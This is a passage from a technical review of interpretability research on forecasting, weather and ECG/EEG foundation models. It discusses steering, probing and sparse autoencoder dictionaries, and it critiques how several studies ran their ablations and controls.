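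### From readable concepts to forecasts

Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, tried to change forecasts by steering. They ran many artificial sine waves and straight lines through a model and took the median activations for each group. When they added the difference between the medians to the model's activations as it processed a flat series, the output became periodic. A difference computed from rising series produced a trend, and a mixture of the two differences produced a rising wave.

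Steering a single token was not enough, so they had to steer every token. Their edit contains a separate vector for every position at every layer, so it may have added the wave patch by patch rather than strengthened one general feature for periodicity. A latent's direction, however, is the same at every position. They also measured where in MOMENT each concept was readable. Telling a wave from a line requires the whole series, while the first and last patches are enough to tell rising from falling. They found no particular place where amplitude was readable, perhaps because normalisation removes it.

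Steering shows that a large edit can produce a pattern, but not that the model responds correctly when the pattern is in its input. Yang and colleagues tested this with pairs of series that differ in one parameter and share the same noise. If a steeper slope should raise the next three values by 1, 2 and 3, but the forecasts rise by 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the response is 0.5 because the forecasts change by half as much as they should. Yang and colleagues then divided this by the response of a forecaster that knows the formula. Here are four of the nine models, with the readability score first and the response second.

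| Model | Trend | Frequency of oscillation | Seasonal dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.00, 0.91 | 0.80, 0.64 | 0.93, 0.71 |
| TimesFM 3 | 0.37, 1.01 | 0.76, 0.46 | 0.93, 0.57 |
| Moirai | 1.00, 0.12 | 0.59, 0.03 | 0.63, −0.01 |
| Timer-XL | 1.00, −0.82 | 0.62, 0.05 | 0.84, 0.23 |

Across all 63 combinations, the median response was 0.46. A probe can read the slope almost perfectly from Timer-XL, yet Timer-XL's forecast moves the wrong way when the slope increases. TimesFM 3's forecasts respond to slope almost exactly as they should, although a linear probe can barely read the slope from the model, and a nonlinear probe did not fix this. Failing to find a slope latent in a dictionary for TimesFM 3 would therefore not show that slope has no effect on its forecasts.

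The result also appeared when Yang and colleagues added trends and waves to a real dataset, ETTh1. The probes still worked well, but the median response was −0.50 for trend and 0.36 for waves. The response depended on the background data, and strong trends added to electricity and weather data gave responses of 0.89 and 0.71.

They also calculated which change to the activations would produce the correct forecast. Making that change directly worked in all 63 cases. But the change caused by the altered input had a median cosine similarity of only 0.028 with the calculated one, and 99.6% of its squared length lay in directions that, to first order, have no effect on the forecast. The second figure is less striking given that the forecast has only 16 values, so at most 16 of the hundreds of independent directions can affect it to first order. The result is still a concern for dictionary learning,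 because reconstruction loss rewards a dictionary for capturing every large change in the activations, whether or not the forecast depends on it.

Mavani and colleagues found a similar result on real data. They blended activations from series that were about to become bursty into Toto's activations for calmer series. The output of a probe for future burstiness changed as intended, but on average fewer than half the forecasts were burstier than those made by blending in activations from a randomly chosen series.

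### Adding time order to dictionaries

An ordinary sparse autoencoder encodes each vector separately, and training shuffles the vectors, so it can't use their order. As a result, latents in language models tend to represent single words rather than the topic of a passage. Two teams have modified sparse autoencoders for language models to use order.

In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) reserve 20% of the latents for high-level concepts. As in a Matryoshka autoencoder, these latents are trained to reconstruct the activation on their own, and the other latents fill in the rest. An additional loss trains the high-level latents to have activations more similar to those on the preceding token than to those from other texts in the batch. On a sequence made up of Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and the Bhagavad Gita, the most active latents changed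 at the boundaries between texts, while those of a Matryoshka autoencoder changed at almost every token. Probes on the temporal autoencoder's latents were also better at identifying the subject of a passage, with little or no loss of accuracy in identifying parts of speech.

This design fixes in advance how many latents should be slow. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let each latent learn its own speed. The encoder produces an activation aₜ at each token as usual, but the decoder uses a running state:

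hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ

With λ = 0, the state is the current activation. With λ = 0.9, an activation of 10 followed by zeros gives states of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which halve about every seven tokens. Training raises a latent's λ if carrying its past activations forward helps reconstruct later vectors. Most latents were fast, and a few were very slow. The slowest ones predicted the subject of a passage nearly as well as latents chosen with subject labels, although training did not specify which latents should carry topics.

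Both teams tested their methods on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, not on time series, but some of the ideas should carry over. Trend and volatility often last for many steps, so a loss that favours steady latents suits them. It suits change points and spikes badly, and a dictionary would have to represent those with its unconstrained latents. Learning the speed of each latent avoids having to decide beforehand which ones should be steady, but the decay set by λ is measured in tokens rather than hours. In Chronos, a half-life of seven tokens is seven hours if the readings are hourly and a week if they are daily. In Chronos-2, where each patch holds 16 readings, seven patches cover 112 readings. A history of 256 readings has only 16 patches, which leaves little room for different speeds.

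Some of these models also have less need to carry information forward. In Chronos-2 and the Chronos encoder, each position can draw on later positions as well as earlier ones, so a single vector may already describe the whole series.

Neither method is designed for recurrence. A latent for the evening peak in demand should be active for a few hours each evening and inactive for the rest of the day, but a decaying state will have faded by the next evening. One could adapt Bhalla and colleagues' loss to compare vectors that are one period apart. This would favor latents that recur daily, but the researcher would have to know the period in advance.

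## Sparse dictionaries in forecasting models

Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, trained what seem to be the first dictionaries for a time series foundation model. The model was Chronos-T5-Large, the largest version of Chronos, with 710 million parameters and a 1,024-dimensional residual stream. Its 24-block encoder processes the history, and its 24-block decoder generates the forecast one value at a time, using cross-attention to draw on the encoder's output.

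Mishra trained a separate TopK autoencoder at each of six points: encoder blocks 5, 11 and 23 (the last), decoder blocks 11 and 23, and the cross-attention output at decoder block 11. Each dictionary had 8,192 latents, with 64 active per vector.

### Naming the latents in Chronos

To name the latents, Mishra ran synthetic series with known trends, seasonality, level shifts, frequencies and noise through the model. Each latent took the name of the property its activations correlated with most strongly, or "unknown" if no correlation reached a threshold.

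| Encoder block | Latents with a label | Active latents | Most common label | Latents labelled "seasonality" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.8% | High frequency (97) | 12 |
| 11 | 25.8% | 23.3% | Upward level shift (1,024) | 45 |
| 23 | 59.8% | 54.0% | Seasonality (1,439) | 1,439 |

In the three decoder dictionaries, only 3.1–5.5% of latents got a label. Across all six, 82.8% had none.

Mishra interprets the encoder results as a hierarchy in which early blocks pick up simple local properties, middle blocks detect changes, and the last block holds a rich description of the whole series. Seasonality appears late, which fits the probing studies, where frequency was often easiest to read in the deeper layers. But the share of latents with a label is close to the share that are active. A simpler reading is that nearly every active latent got a label, and that the last block looks richest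 because training left far fewer unused latents there. If so, the labelling threshold was probably lenient, and most of the unlabelled encoder latents are unused.

Block 11 has 1,024 latents labelled for upward level shifts and fewer than ten for downward ones. There is no obvious reason for a general forecaster to have a hundred times as many latents for rises as for falls, so the labels may partly reflect the choice of synthetic series. Mishra calls the labelling heuristic and did not repeat it on a second training run or on a version of Chronos with random weights.

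### What 392 ablations measured

Mishra then removed latents while Chronos forecast the next 64 readings in ETT, a benchmark of measurements from electricity transformers. The outcome measure was the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Chronos draws several sample forecasts, and CRPS grades them together. For samples X₁ to Xₙ and a true value y,

CRPS = average of |Xᵢ − y| − ½ × average of |Xᵢ − Xⱼ|

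where the second average runs over all pairs of samples, including each sample with itself. The first term penalises samples that are far from the truth. The second gives credit for spread, so that false certainty doesn't pay. If the samples are 8, 10, 12 and 14 and the true value is 11, the score is 2 − 1.25 = 0.75. If all four samples are 13, the second term is zero and the score is 2, the ordinary absolute error. Lower is better, and the units are those of the data.

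For each ablation, Mishra set one latent to zero, decoded the rest, put the result back into the model and subtracted the original CRPS from the new one. In a second test, Mishra removed the latents cumulatively.

| Encoder block | Latents tested | Median rise in CRPS from removing one | Largest rise | Standard deviation | CRPS as latents are removed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 5.12 | 7.05 to 21.54 |
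| 11 | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 6.95 | 2.61 to 25.32 |
| 23 | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 2.07 | 3.62 to 2.73 |
| 23, larger test | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 0.03 | 3.59 to 3.58 |

In all 392 ablations, removing a single latent made the forecasts worse. Mishra concludes that every latent tested carries information that the model uses and can't recover from the other latents.

The last row is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Removing each of 200 latents on its own worsened the forecasts by about 2.37, but removing all 200 together did not worsen them at all. Redundancy would produce the opposite pattern, because removing latents that duplicate one another should do little harm one at a time and much more harm together. For both results to hold, the 200 effects would have to cancel almost perfectly.

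A more likely explanation is that the autoencoder's reconstruction error causes the 2.37 increase. This is inferred from the numbers, and Mishra doesn't report it. The paper describes patching the decoded vector into the model and doesn't mention adding the reconstruction error back. If "original" means the untouched model, every ablation includes the same reconstruction error, which can make a latent with no effect look important. The untouched model would then score about 1.22, the reconstruction alone would raise that to about 3.59, and each latent's own effect would be a few hundredths at most.

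The starting values in the last column also suggest this. The cumulative runs use the same test settings but start at 7.05, 2.61 and 3.62, and an unedited model's score can't depend on which layer will be edited. Unless sampling noise is very large, these values already include a reconstruction.

Passing the full reconstruction through block 23 with no latent removed would show whether the single ablations there measured the effect of the latents or the autoencoder's reconstruction error. A CRPS near 3.59 would mean they measured reconstruction error, while a CRPS near 1.2 would mean that the latents do matter individually, despite the strange joint result. Mishra could also add the reconstruction error back before each ablation and see how much of the 2.37 increase remains.

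A constant offset can't explain the results at blocks 5 and 11, where the effects of single ablations varied widely and cumulative removal made forecasts far worse. Chronos probably depends on some of those latents, but how much is uncertain because Mishra used only 256 stretches of data and four samples per forecast for these blocks. At block 23, the largest rise was 11.65 in a test of the same size, but a larger test, with 1,024 stretches and eight samples, showed no rise above 2.44. If the two tests shared latents, as seems likely, most of the 11.65 rise was noise, and the record rise of 38.61 at block 11 should be checked with the larger test too.

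Mishra also suggests that removing latents from the last block improves forecasts by adapting a general model to ETT, but the improvement, from 3.62 to 2.73, appeared only in the small test. The paper bases its broader conclusion, that Chronos relies on detecting abrupt changes rather than periodic patterns, on the label counts and ablation scores at block 11. But Mishra doesn't report that the latents whose removal worsened forecasts were the ones labelled as level shifts.

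### A weather model with the error kept

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, had already used the safer procedure on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, which forecasts maps rather than single series. GraphCast uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead. Internally, it represents each of 40,962 points around the globe as a vector of 512 numbers. MacMillan and Ouellette trained a dictionary on the middle of its 16 layers, with 4,096 latents, 32 of them active at each point.

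One latent fired on tropical cyclones and detected them with an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. MacMillan and Ouellette strengthened or weakened this latent, adding the reconstruction error back. The predicted storms grew stronger or weaker, and their wind and pressure changed together in a physically consistent way. This is better evidence that a forecasting model uses a latent than anything in the Chronos study, though it concerns one latent in one kind of model.

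A dictionary trained on a GraphCast with random weights also had latents with daily and seasonal rhythms, because the weather itself has them. A latent that rises and falls every 24 hours is therefore not evidence that a model has learned about days, and the same caution applies to the seasonality latents in Chronos. However, the trained model's latents followed weather systems, while those from the random model mostly fired on fixed regions of the globe.

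Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, tested whether the cyclone latent reappears after retraining. They trained five dictionaries from different seeds at every layer and compared them with records of 205 storms. In the middle layer, every run had a latent that tracked storms, but the best latent's median F1 ranged from 0.345 to 0.512 across runs. Its lead over the runner-up ranged from 0.027 to 0.308, so some runs produced one clear cyclone latent, while in others the runner-up tracked storms almost as well.

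Liu and colleagues conclude that individual latents change between runs but their overall organisation recurs. The evidence that the organisation recurs is weaker. For each run, they took the four latents that best matched storm positions and measured how evenly the four shared the match, on a scale that can only run from 1 to 4. More strikingly, the best position latent in early layers matched where the storm was, while in later layers it better matched where the storm would be six hours later. One would hope to see this in a model that computes a forecast step by step.

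### Whether a small forecaster needs superposition

Dictionaries with more latents than dimensions make most sense if the model represents more features than it has dimensions. In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) doubts that small forecasting models do this. Yıldırım tested a one-layer version of PatchTST, which cuts each variable's history into overlapping patches of 16 readings. The model's vectors had 16 to 128 dimensions, depending on the dataset, but its forecasts were about as good as published results from a deeper PatchTST on most of the eight benchmarks.

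Yıldırım trained ReLU dictionaries on the MLP neurons, with half as many latents as neurons, the same number, or four times as many. If the layer packed many features into few neurons, a bigger dictionary should separate them and preserve the forecasts better. When the reconstructions replaced the activations, going from the smallest to the largest dictionary changed forecast error by only 0.214% on average. Amplifying the ten most active latents fivefold moved the forecasts by about 0.03 standard deviations of the data.

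This finding supports the title's modest claim that a model can forecast these benchmarks well without superposition. Simple linear models also do well on them, and Yıldırım thinks both results occur because the data don't require many features. The finding is weaker evidence about what the layer contains, because the larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better, with about half the error on one ETT dataset. The added latents therefore captured something real that the forecast didn't need. Yang and colleagues similarly found that in larger models, most of the change in the activations lay in directions that didn't affect the forecast. Outside the traffic data, at most 7% of the larger dictionaries' latents were dead, although Yıldırım's abstract describes much of those dictionaries as inactive.

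### TSAE and a dictionary for each variable

Forecasting data often contain several variables, such as the load and the oil temperature of a transformer. Liu and Xie (2026), in *TSAE*, designed an autoencoder for this case and tested it mainly on PatchTST. For the activation vector h of a patch from variable c, the reconstruction is

ĥ = D_shared z_shared + D_c z_private + b

All variables use the shared dictionary, while D_c is a smaller private dictionary that only variable c can use. A steep rise might look alike in every variable and get a shared latent, while a pattern found only in the oil temperature could get a private one. Nothing forces this division, so if training produces it, it does so because the private dictionaries are small.

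The encoder is Gated to limit shrinkage. This matters more for measurements than for text, since shrunken activations would give the wrong steepness for a slope.

A third component discourages latents from flickering between neighbouring patches. It adds to the loss the average of

w × (sum of the absolute changes in the latents from patch p to patch p + 1), with w = exp(−dist² / 2σ²)

Here dist is the root-mean-square difference between the two patches of raw data after normalisation, and σ is 1. Two similar patches at a distance of 0.2 have a weight of 0.98, so the loss strongly penalises any change in their latents. At a distance of 2, as after a sudden jump, the weight is 0.14 and the latents can change with little penalty. This largely avoids the problem that a loss favouring steady latents has with change points.

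After the main training, Liu and Xie briefly fine-tune the autoencoder so that PatchTST gives the same forecast from ĥ as from h.

They also propose TSEVAL, a set of six checks, on the grounds that no single score can establish what a latent means:

1. Fidelity: how accurately the reconstruction matches h.
2. Coherence: whether a latent's activations are concentrated in particular variables and situations.
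3. Calibration: how closely its strength follows the best match among eight measurable properties of the raw patch, such as slope or volatility.
4. Forecast sensitivity: how much forecast error rises when the latent is set to zero, compared with the full reconstruction.
5. Hidden control: whether subtracting the latent's contribution from the original h has the same effect.
6. Input baselines: whether the latent adds anything to methods that only mark the important parts of the input.

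The fourth check uses the baseline that would settle the Chronos question, and the fifth keeps the reconstruction error in place.

Liu and Xie compared TSAE with four standard designs at similar levels of activity, using three seeds each. The table gives forecast-reconstruction error, which measures how much the forecast changes when ĥ replaces h, and the correlation between latents and physical properties.

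| Dataset | Forecast-reconstruction error × 1,000, TSAE | Next best | Physical correlation, TSAE | Best other design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 5.10 | 5.33 (ReLU with L1) | 0.54 | 0.65 (ReLU with L1) |
| ETTh2 | 2.70 | 3.66 (ReLU with L1) | 0.57 | 0.75 (JumpReLU) |
| ETTm1 | 5.00 | 5.50 (ReLU with L1) | 0.57 | 0.60 (TopK) |
| Weather | 2.52 | 2.84 (Gated) | 0.31 | 0.32 (JumpReLU) |

On the three ETT datasets, TSAE's forecast-reconstruction error is 4.3% to 26.4% lower than the next best. However, only TSAE had the fine-tuning stage, which trains directly for this kind of accuracy. It also had more latents in total. Each patch can use 2,048 latents in every design, but TSAE has 3,584 on data with seven variables, with 1,792 shared and 256 private to each variable. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these advantages from those of TSAE's structure.

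The physical correlations matter more for naming latents, and on each dataset at least one simpler design did better on them than TSAE, though several of the gaps are within the variation between seeds. The accuracy ranking also changed with the forecaster. TSAE ranked first on iTransformer, which makes one vector per variable, but on the linear model DLinear its error was 7.91, compared with 6.88 for a Gated autoencoder.

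TSAE's latents switched less between neighbouring patches than those of any other design. Most of this reduction seems to come from the private dictionaries. Removing them raised the switching rate by 39–69%, while removing the temporal penalty raised it by only about 6%. Liu and Xie didn't hold the total number of latents or their activity fixed in these tests, so the comparison is rough.

### Matched controls and the width of the model

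To test whether PatchTST uses the latents, Liu and Xie picked some that tracked a physical property and paired each with a control latent that tracked it less well but fired about as often. On ETTh1, for example, two shared latents had correlations of 0.74 and 0.72 with the steepness of the patch. They set one latent at a time to zero and measured how far the forecast moved from the one made with the full reconstruction. Removing the chosen shared latents moved it 2.04 to 2.40 times as far as removing their controls, depending on the dataset. For private latents, the ratio was 2.97 on ETTh1 but 1.06 and 1.30 on the other two datasets.

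This is a fairer test than the Chronos ablations because both sides of the comparison include reconstruction error, but it covers only a few selected latents from one seed. The control latents are matched to the chosen ones on how often they fire but not on how strongly, so removing a chosen latent might change the forecast more just because it contributes a longer vector. Scaling the two removed vectors to the same length would rule that out.

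A more basic difficulty is that Liu and Xie's code is hardly sparse. They aimed for 256 active latents per patch, an eighth of those available. They don't report the width of their PatchTST, but the vectors in Yıldırım's version had 16 numbers for the ETT datasets and no more than 128 for any other. If Liu and Xie's vectors were no wider, their target was more active latents than each vector had entries. Mishra's dictionaries used only 64 active latents to describe vectors of 1,024 numbers.

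If their model is similar, the code uses 256 active latents for a vector of about 128 numbers. A dictionary with two latents for each axis, one for positive values and one for negative, can copy any 128-number vector exactly with at most 128 active latents, without finding any structure. Low reconstruction error with 256 active latents would therefore not be evidence that activations are sparse sums of features. Even at a width of 512, the code would use half as many active latents as there are dimensions. A single latent can still track slope and affect the forecast, but a full account of one patch would involve about 256 latents.

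### MOMENT, Chronos-2 and TimesFM

Two shorter studies report encouraging results on other foundation models. In *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models*, Divo and colleagues find sparse latents that match coherent temporal patterns in a model that Yıldırım identifies as Chronos-2. *TimeSAE* applies the method to the residual stream of MOMENT. Its codes are 99.9% zeros and capture 79% of the variance, and steering single latents shifts the forecasts predictably and linearly. The abstract's claim that this confirms the linear representation hypothesis is too strong, because a small push along almost any direction changes a smooth network's output roughly in proportion to the push, whether or not the direction represents anything.

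Yang and colleagues studied models including Chronos-2, TimesFM 3 and Moirai without using dictionaries. They found that a small set of shared directions could summarise the activation edits that would correct the forecasts. As a control, they shuffled the targets so that each edit aimed at a forecast change belonging to a different input. The set of directions was often about as small as before. A few directions that steer forecasts well are therefore easy to find, and finding them doesn't identify the directions that represent trend or frequency.

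They also trained a linear readout on the unedited activations to predict which edit each input needed. Applying the predicted edits raised the median response from 0.23 to 0.58, where 1 is correct. The activations contained information that would have improved the forecasts, but the models had not fully used it.

### Explaining a forecaster from the outside

*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) feeds the time series itself, rather than the forecaster's activations, into a sparse autoencoder, which turns it into a few active concepts and then back into a series. The method only needs to query the forecaster, so it can explain models such as TimeGPT, which outsiders can use only through an online interface.

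The loss has three terms besides reconstruction and sparsity. The first penalises the squared difference between the forecaster's output for the original series, f(x), and its output for the reconstructed series, f(x̃). The second tests whether new combinations of concepts are recovered after being decoded into a series and encoded again. The third is lower when changing a given concept has a similar effect on the forecaster's output across different series.

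Oublal and colleagues score an explanation by removing the concepts it marks as relevant, decoding the rest and measuring how far the forecaster's output moves. With PatchTST as the forecaster, TimeSAE scored 2.12 on ETTh1 and 2.09 on ETTh2, against 1.90 and 1.70 for the best rivals. A rival method did slightly better on heart traces and on the movements of long jumpers. The score compares the altered series with the original rather than with the full reconstruction, so a poor decoder could raise it, much as reconstruction error may have inflated the Chronos ablations. Decoder error doesn't seem to be the main effect here, because the score in a test on synthetic series fell from 2.12 to 1.31 when Oublal and colleagues dropped the term that keeps f(x̃) close to f(x).

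A good explanation of this kind identifies the input patterns that matter to the output, which may be all that a grid operator needs, but it can't identify how the forecaster computes the output from them. Suppose one model copies yesterday's readings and another estimates the period and phase of a daily wave. On a perfectly regular series, both give the same forecast. If they also respond alike to every altered series in the test, TimeSAE can't distinguish them, though a dictionary trained on their activations might. TimeSAE's concepts also belong to its own autoencoder, so it could describe the second model's behaviour with a concept for "evening peak" even if that model represents only a period and a phase.

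## Sparse dictionaries in medical signal models

Doctors have named many of the patterns in heart and brain recordings, so researchers can check a medical model's latents against an expert vocabulary that most time series lack. An electrocardiogram, or ECG, measures the heart's voltage at the skin. The standard ECG has 12 leads, each measuring from a different angle. A normal heartbeat has a small P wave when the upper chambers activate, a sharp QRS complex when the lower chambers activate, and a T wave when the lower chambers recover. Cardiologists define many diagnoses by the shape and timing of these waves. In right bundle branch block, for example, the right lower chamber activates late, which widens the QRS complex and usually adds a second peak in lead V1. A latent for this diagnosis should be active in patients who have the block, near the end of the QRS complex in leads V1 and V2.

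### Naming latents by lead and beat

In *CADENCE*, Duan, Al-Kindi and Naik (July 2026) trained a BatchTopK autoencoder on activations from CSFM, a foundation model pretrained on data from 1.7 million people. CSFM cuts each lead into 100-millisecond patches, so a ten-second, 12-lead recording gives 12 × 100 = 1,200 activation vectors, each with 768 numbers. The training set was nine million vectors from the last of CSFM's six layers. The autoencoder had 8,192 latents, with an average of 128 active per vector, and explained 96.8% of the variance.

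They name each latent by where it fires, without using any diagnosis. A program takes the eight recordings that activate the latent most and adds up its activation on each lead. If one lead has more than half the total, the name starts with that lead. Otherwise the program looks for an anatomical group of leads, or uses "global" if at least nine leads take part. It then finds the peak of each QRS complex and averages the latent's activation by distance from that peak. A latent most active one patch before the peak gets the name "QRS-onset", and one most active two patches after it gets "ST-segment", the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave. If more than half of the active patches lie outside a window around each beat, the name is "rhythm".

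These names are reproducible but coarse. One patch is about as long as a normal QRS complex, so "QRS-onset" and "QRS" are only one patch apart.

Some of the latents are easy to recognise on the trace. One fires on a premature, unusually wide beat but not on the normal beats around it. Another, which fires on the flat line between beats, identifies sinus bradycardia, a slow but regular heartbeat, with an AUC of 0.98. The flat line looks much the same at any heart rate, so attention has presumably brought in information about the beats on either side.

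### What share of the latents match known physiology

Duan and colleagues give several counts that bear on this question, and they differ widely.

| Latents | Number | Share of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8,192 | 100% |
| Not dead | 6,482 | 79% |
| Clear enough to describe automatically | 2,991 | 37% |
| Specific to one diagnosis or similar finding | 459 | 6% |

The 2,991 latents passed a filter that requires them to fire often enough, strongly enough and on few enough leads. Passing it doesn't mean a latent matches anything in cardiology. A language model described a random 1,000 of them and then used each description to predict activations on new pieces of ECG. The median rank correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.65. This figure doesn't apply to the whole dictionary, because the filter removes latents spread over many leads, which accounted for almost all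 the failed descriptions in a pilot and were excluded for that reason.

The count of 459 is probably inflated, because the researchers tried 16 combinations of size and sparsity and chose the one with the highest count. It probably also leaves out some valid latents, since it would miss a latent for a real waveform if no diagnosis on their list depends on that waveform.

For the 16 diagnoses they studied most closely, the best latent had an average AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the best single coordinate of CSFM's vectors. Probes that combined all the latents scored 0.946, compared with 0.929 for probes on the original vectors. However, the researchers summarised each recording differently for the two kinds of probe, using the highest activation anywhere in the recording for latents and the average over all 1,200 patches for the original vectors. If a premature beat produces a value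 of 10 on 24 patches and zero elsewhere, the maximum is 10 but the average is 0.2. Kantamneni and colleagues found that much of a similar advantage in language models disappeared once the baseline could also choose which tokens to use.

The diagnoses came from keywords in the ECG machines' automatic reports, which is a weak standard, so the researchers also tested the dictionary on PTB-XL without retraining it. PTB-XL is a collection of ECGs from another country with labels from cardiologists. The best latents had an average AUC of 0.825 there, compared with 0.720 for the best coordinates. The PTB-XL result is the better evidence that some latents match physiology and not just the quirks of one hospital's machines.

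### An ablation with a foregone result

Duan and colleagues also removed latents to see whether they act as "functional units" of the model. They trained a linear predictor on CSFM's average vector for each of four targets, such as left bundle branch block. They then zeroed the activation of the latent that contributed most to the predictor's output. The output for left bundle branch block fell by 0.62, while removing either of two control latents left it unchanged.

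A linear predictor with weights w has the output w · x, plus a constant. Removing a latent with average activation z and direction d therefore changes the output by −z(w · d). The researchers picked the latent for which z(w · d) was largest, so the output had to fall. They chose one of the controls to be perpendicular to w, so removing it could not change the output. The result measures how much of the predictor's output depends on one latent, but the researchers added the predictor after CSFM had learned to fill in hidden stretches of signal. A test of whether CSFM itself uses a latent would change the latent at an earlier layer and check whether the filled-in signal changes as the latent's name suggests.

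### Six heart models at matched dictionary sizes

*ECG-InterpBench* (Duan, 2026), also from July, compares CSFM with five other ECG models. The benchmark consists of 450 autoencoders, one for each combination of six models, five depths, five dictionary sizes and three seeds. All six models have vectors of 768 numbers, so the dictionary sizes are the same for every model, from 768 to 24,576 latents. Each dictionary has an average of 96 active latents.

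Without this matching, an apparent difference between two models could come from their autoencoders. The average share of dead latents rose from 2% with the smallest dictionaries to 60% with the largest, although the models hadn't changed. A larger dictionary also gives a researcher more chances to find a latent that correlates by chance with a variable such as heart rate.

Some rankings of the six models depended on size more than others. The order for reconstruction accuracy was the same at every size. When Duan ranked the models by how well single latents track clinical measurements, changing the size reversed at most two of the 15 pairs. When the ranking used the share of measurements that at least one latent tracks with a correlation of at least 0.2, changing the size reversed up to three pairs.

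HuBERT-ECG was the easiest model to reconstruct, but its latents were second worst at tracking measurements such as heart rate and QRS duration. The next table compares ways of reading 49 such measurements using dictionaries of 6,144 latents. The numbers are average correlations on new patients.

| Model | All coordinates | All latents | Best coordinate | Best latent | Best random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
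| CARDIAC-FM | 0.764 | 0.677 | 0.377 | 0.320 | 0.232 |
| CSFM | 0.651 | 0.536 | 0.301 | 0.266 | 0.190 |
| ECG-FM | 0.766 | 0.675 | 0.385 | 0.321 | 0.243 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.726 | 0.645 | 0.421 | 0.342 | 0.290 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.665 | 0.565 | 0.325 | 0.265 | 0.231 |
| ST-MEM | 0.725 | 0.615 | 0.379 | 0.311 | 0.245 |

In all six models, the best single coordinate tracks the measurements better than the best latent, even though there are eight times as many latents to choose from. Duan emphasises that latents beat random directions and reports the comparison with coordinates only in an appendix.

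One possible reason the best latents scored only 81–88% as high as the best coordinates is that latents can't be negative. If heart rate follows a bell curve, a latent that tracks it perfectly above the average and is zero below has a correlation of only 0.86 with it, which could account for most of the gap. The random directions also went through a ReLU, so they are a fairer comparison than the coordinates in this respect.

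The result is still hard to reconcile with CADENCE, where the best latents beat the best coordinates on the same model, and also on 49 measurements from PTB-XL. CADENCE trains its dictionary on patches and keeps each latent's maximum across the recording, whereas the benchmark seems to train on one vector per recording, in which averaging has already removed brief events. Whether a dictionary beats the raw coordinates of an ECG model may depend mostly on how a study gets from patches to whole recordings.

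Latents did better than coordinates when Duan used them for editing. Each edit changed a linear readout of one measurement by a fixed amount, and Duan measured how much the readouts of other kinds of measurement changed with it. For CSFM, the unwanted change was 2.13 times the intended one when the edit used coordinates, and 0.94 times when it used latents. Latents did better in all five models that qualified for the test, though only 5 to 15 of the 49 measurements qualified in each. Like the predictors in CADENCE, these readouts are additions to the model.

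Retraining changed individual latents a great deal. In a repeat of the benchmark on MIMIC-IV-ECG, the American collection that CADENCE used for training, matched latents from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of only 0.29 to 0.38, depending on the model. The subspaces they spanned overlapped by 0.70 to 0.78, where 1 is complete overlap. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. Of the six models, CSFM had the least reproducible latents and the most reproducible subspace. A second run of CADENCE might well therefore divide the same heart rhythms between different latents.

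### Alpha waves and the size of the edit

Brain researchers applied sparse autoencoders to this kind of model before CADENCE, which Duan and colleagues call the first use of the method on a foundation model for physiological signals. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) put a sparse autoencoder inside a transformer for recordings of brain cells, before Mishra tried the method on Chronos. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (May 2026), Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on SleepFM, REVE and LaBraM, three transformers that take in electroencephalograms (EEGs), which measure the brain's voltage at the scalp.

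Most latents in sparse dictionaries for medical signal models may have no clinical name. *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* (2026) tested TopK dictionaries with 1 to 64 times as many latents as the model's vectors have dimensions. In larger dictionaries, fewer of the latents that matched a labelled domain matched several. But at every size, most latents matched none. These unmatched latents may be meaningless, or they may respond to something in sleep recordings that nobody labelled.

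Neurologists often describe EEGs by frequency. Alpha waves, at 8 to 12 cycles per second (Hz), are typically strong when a person is awake and relaxed with their eyes closed. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (Cao, Li and Zhu, September 2026) showed that it can be badly misleading to look for alpha latents by filtering these waves out of the recording and seeing which latents change.

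The researchers used two EEG models, REVE and CBraMod, and an image model, DINOv3, which received each EEG as a picture. They tested each model on three datasets and at three depths, with a TopK dictionary for each of the 27 combinations. They measured how often each latent fires before and after an edit and averaged the absolute changes over all latents. Removing alpha waves changed these firing rates 7.33 times as much, on average, as removing an equally wide control band at 30–34 Hz. By itself, this result looks like strong evidence that the latents are sensitive to alpha waves.

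But EEGs contain much more power at low frequencies, so removing alpha also changes the recording far more than removing the control band does. Cao and colleagues therefore weakened the larger edit in each trial until both edits distorted the signal equally. For example, if removing alpha gives a squared distortion of 0.64 and removing the control band gives 0.01, they would mix 12.5% of the alpha-free signal with 87.5% of the original, because the square root of 0.01/0.64 is 0.125. After this correction, the average ratio fell from 7.33 to 1.42, and alpha had no advantage in 8 of the 27 combinations.

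The remaining effect varied by model. REVE's ratio was above 1 in all nine of its combinations and averaged 1.81. CBraMod averaged 1.41, and DINOv3, which never trained on EEGs, averaged 1.02. A separate study, *Probing Spatial and Spectral Grounding in EEG Foundation Models* (2026), also found REVE more sensitive than CBraMod, since REVE could identify much weaker waves added to a recording. REVE trained on about 60,000 hours of EEG from 25,000 people, according to *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026).

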